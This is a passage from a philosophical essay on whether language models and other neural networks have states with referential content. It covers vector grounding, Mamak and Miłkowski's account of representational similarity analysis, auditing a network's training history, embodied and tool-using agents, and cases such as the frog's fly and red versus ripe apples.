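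In a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière restate how language models could meet both conditions. People write about dogs because they have dealt with dogs, so text carries information about dogs. People also learn about some things, such as quarks and ancient cities, through long chains of testimony. Fine-tuning for factual accuracy then selects states that help a model give true answers. They add more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can learn to track the pieces' positions because this helps it predict the next move.

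The first condition is the weaker part of the case. Williams observes that the presence of a word is a poor sign that its referent is present, since people often discuss things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. The word "coconut" in a message is weak evidence that a coconut is nearby. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the relevant information concerns what coconuts are like, and that text carries plenty of it. But the same sentences also carry information about what people write about coconuts, which is the rival referent that Williams wants experiments to exclude.

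Critics have continued to challenge the proposal in 2026. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. In a comment on the 2026 post, a reader objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This doesn't count against the proposal, because Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have states with content and understand nothing. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, points out that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller for guiding successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. The account does seem to give such a device very modest content, and anyone who finds that absurd will want a further condition.

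The history of selection is hard to establish in practice. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose separate checks for whether a mechanism contributes to success now and whether training kept it for that reason. They tried the checks on an agent in a simple grid world and on pretrained word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism helps now, but they could not certify why it was there. Switching off part of a network tests only whether that part contributes now. Testing why training kept it would take controls on the training itself, perhaps by repeating it with the supposed benefit removed, which is possible for small networks but not for the evolution of the frog.

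Quigley and Maynard also require an auditor to record which parts belong to the system and which the auditor supplied. A probe fitted to read a model's states belongs to the measuring instrument. The interpretation that the probe's labels give those states also belongs to the instrument, unless something in the model itself carries out that interpretation.

### A different basis for reading RSA

Mamak and Miłkowski accept that matching geometries do not suffice for representation, but they think RSA reveals more than its critics allow. They describe a correspondence as a pair of mappings between two ways of classifying things. In a brain study, one mapping takes each activity pattern b to the object f(b) that the person was looking at. The other takes each kind of object, such as *animal*, to a type of activity, g(*animal*). The correspondence is perfect if, for every pattern and every kind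 K,

f(b) belongs to K if and only if b belongs to g(K).

For example, someone's patterns would fall in a certain cluster exactly when the person was looking at an animal. Real data never fit perfectly, so Mamak and Miłkowski also accept a partial correspondence, in which the condition holds for only some patterns and kinds. On its own, a partial correspondence is so easy to find that Newman's objection applies again, so the theory needs more than the formula.

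According to Mamak and Miłkowski, a representational similarity analysis (RSA) study involves two correspondences. The first is between the objects and the geometry of the brain's responses, and the second is between that geometry and another brain's or a model's. The first comes from showing people the objects. They say that at this step any neural state could have coded any content, much as any address in a computer's memory can hold any item. So even in a theory based on similarity, causation determines which response goes with which object.

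Mamak and Miłkowski use similarity to explain why neural responses cluster by meaning. Human and monkey visual cortex both separate living from non-living things, with further clusters, such as faces, among the living things. An arbitrary code would not have to produce these clusters, so Mamak and Miłkowski infer that neural systems carry information by means of similarity. The clusters are real, but the inference is weaker than it seems, because Dujmović and colleagues produced a similar hierarchy with single pixels whose positions followed the same categories.

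According to Mamak and Miłkowski, this information becomes representation when a mechanism uses it to guide action and can detect when it is wrong. The brain may sort the same pattern by shape in one pathway and by motion in another, and a conflict between the pathways can reveal an error. Because RSA does not look for such mechanisms, they recommend it as a first step, to help researchers decide where to look for the later processes that use and check the information.

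Shea's account implies that a frog which swallows a dummy has misrepresented it as a fly. Under Mamak and Miłkowski's condition, the frog's signal may represent nothing at all, because they say frogs do not seem to notice any conflict between the signal that made them snap and what arrives on the tongue. By the same standard, a language model would need some way to detect its own errors, and correction by engineers during training might not count. The requirement excludes Kryszak's controller only if the controller cannot detect errors in its own signals, and many controllers can to some extent. But it also excludes simple animals that most biologists would describe as representing their prey.

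Some philosophers deny that content explains anything here. Kohár argued in 2023 that the structure of the internal states is enough to explain a system's success. Mamak and Miłkowski reply that similarity is a relation between two things, so facts about only one of them cannot establish whether it holds. The delivery robot example supports their reply. The robot's states explain why it charges for 60 kilometres, but we also need to know that N is 60 kilometres away to explain why it arrives.

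### Systems that see and act

Much of this debate concerns text-only models, but many current systems are not limited to text. A camera shortens the causal chain between a lemon and the state for "lemon", but it doesn't settle what the state is about, because a model trained only to predict images may have learned only patterns of pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot also does little to settle this if a separate program moves the arm and the model's own states don't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

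Training that connects perception with the results of action makes a greater difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, a robot's joint positions and records of its movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot achieve the right result. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, what counts as success depends on the cup and the shelf, so word statistics explain much less about these states.

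Tools can have a similar effect for an agent without a body. An agent that writes a program, runs it and learns from whether it works gets feedback that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. But this feedback is about the program and the computer, so it supports reference to files and functions more directly than reference to coconuts.

Such agents also make it harder to say which states represent something. Many combine one or more language models with search, an external memory and the ability to run code. If an agent writes a customer's address in a file and reads it later, the content might belong to the model, the file or the whole loop. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. They also warn that the content need not match any human concept, since training may favour features that people have no word for. A researcher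 who looked only for states that match human categories would miss those features.

### What use leaves open

Adding history and use rules out many interpretations that structure allows, but not all of them. If the towns on the robot's road were evenly spaced, its use of distances alone could not show whether state A stood for K or N. The robot's errors could show this, because if an engineer shifts A slightly, only trips to and from K go wrong.

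History can't rule out some other interpretations, because two properties always occurred together. The flies that frogs ate were also food, so the history of the habit fits "fly" and "nutritious object" equally well. The same problem arises with oxygen and H₂O, and with a rabbit and a large part of a rabbit. Someone could also reinterpret the words "use" and "history", but Lewis's answer to the "just more theory" move applies to that too.

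The problem is most practical when it comes from the training data. Suppose a network learns to pick out ripe apples from a collection like the one Pohl and colleagues imagined, in which only the red ones are ripe. One of its states comes to respond to red, and training keeps that state because it leads to the right choices. Later the network rejects a ripe green apple. Perhaps the state was supposed to indicate ripeness and has misrepresented this apple. Or perhaps it has correctly indicated that the apple is not red, and the network's mistake is to treat colour as a sign of ripeness. Both descriptions fit the state's response to the green apple and everything that happened in training, so neither the network's history nor its present use of the state decides between them.
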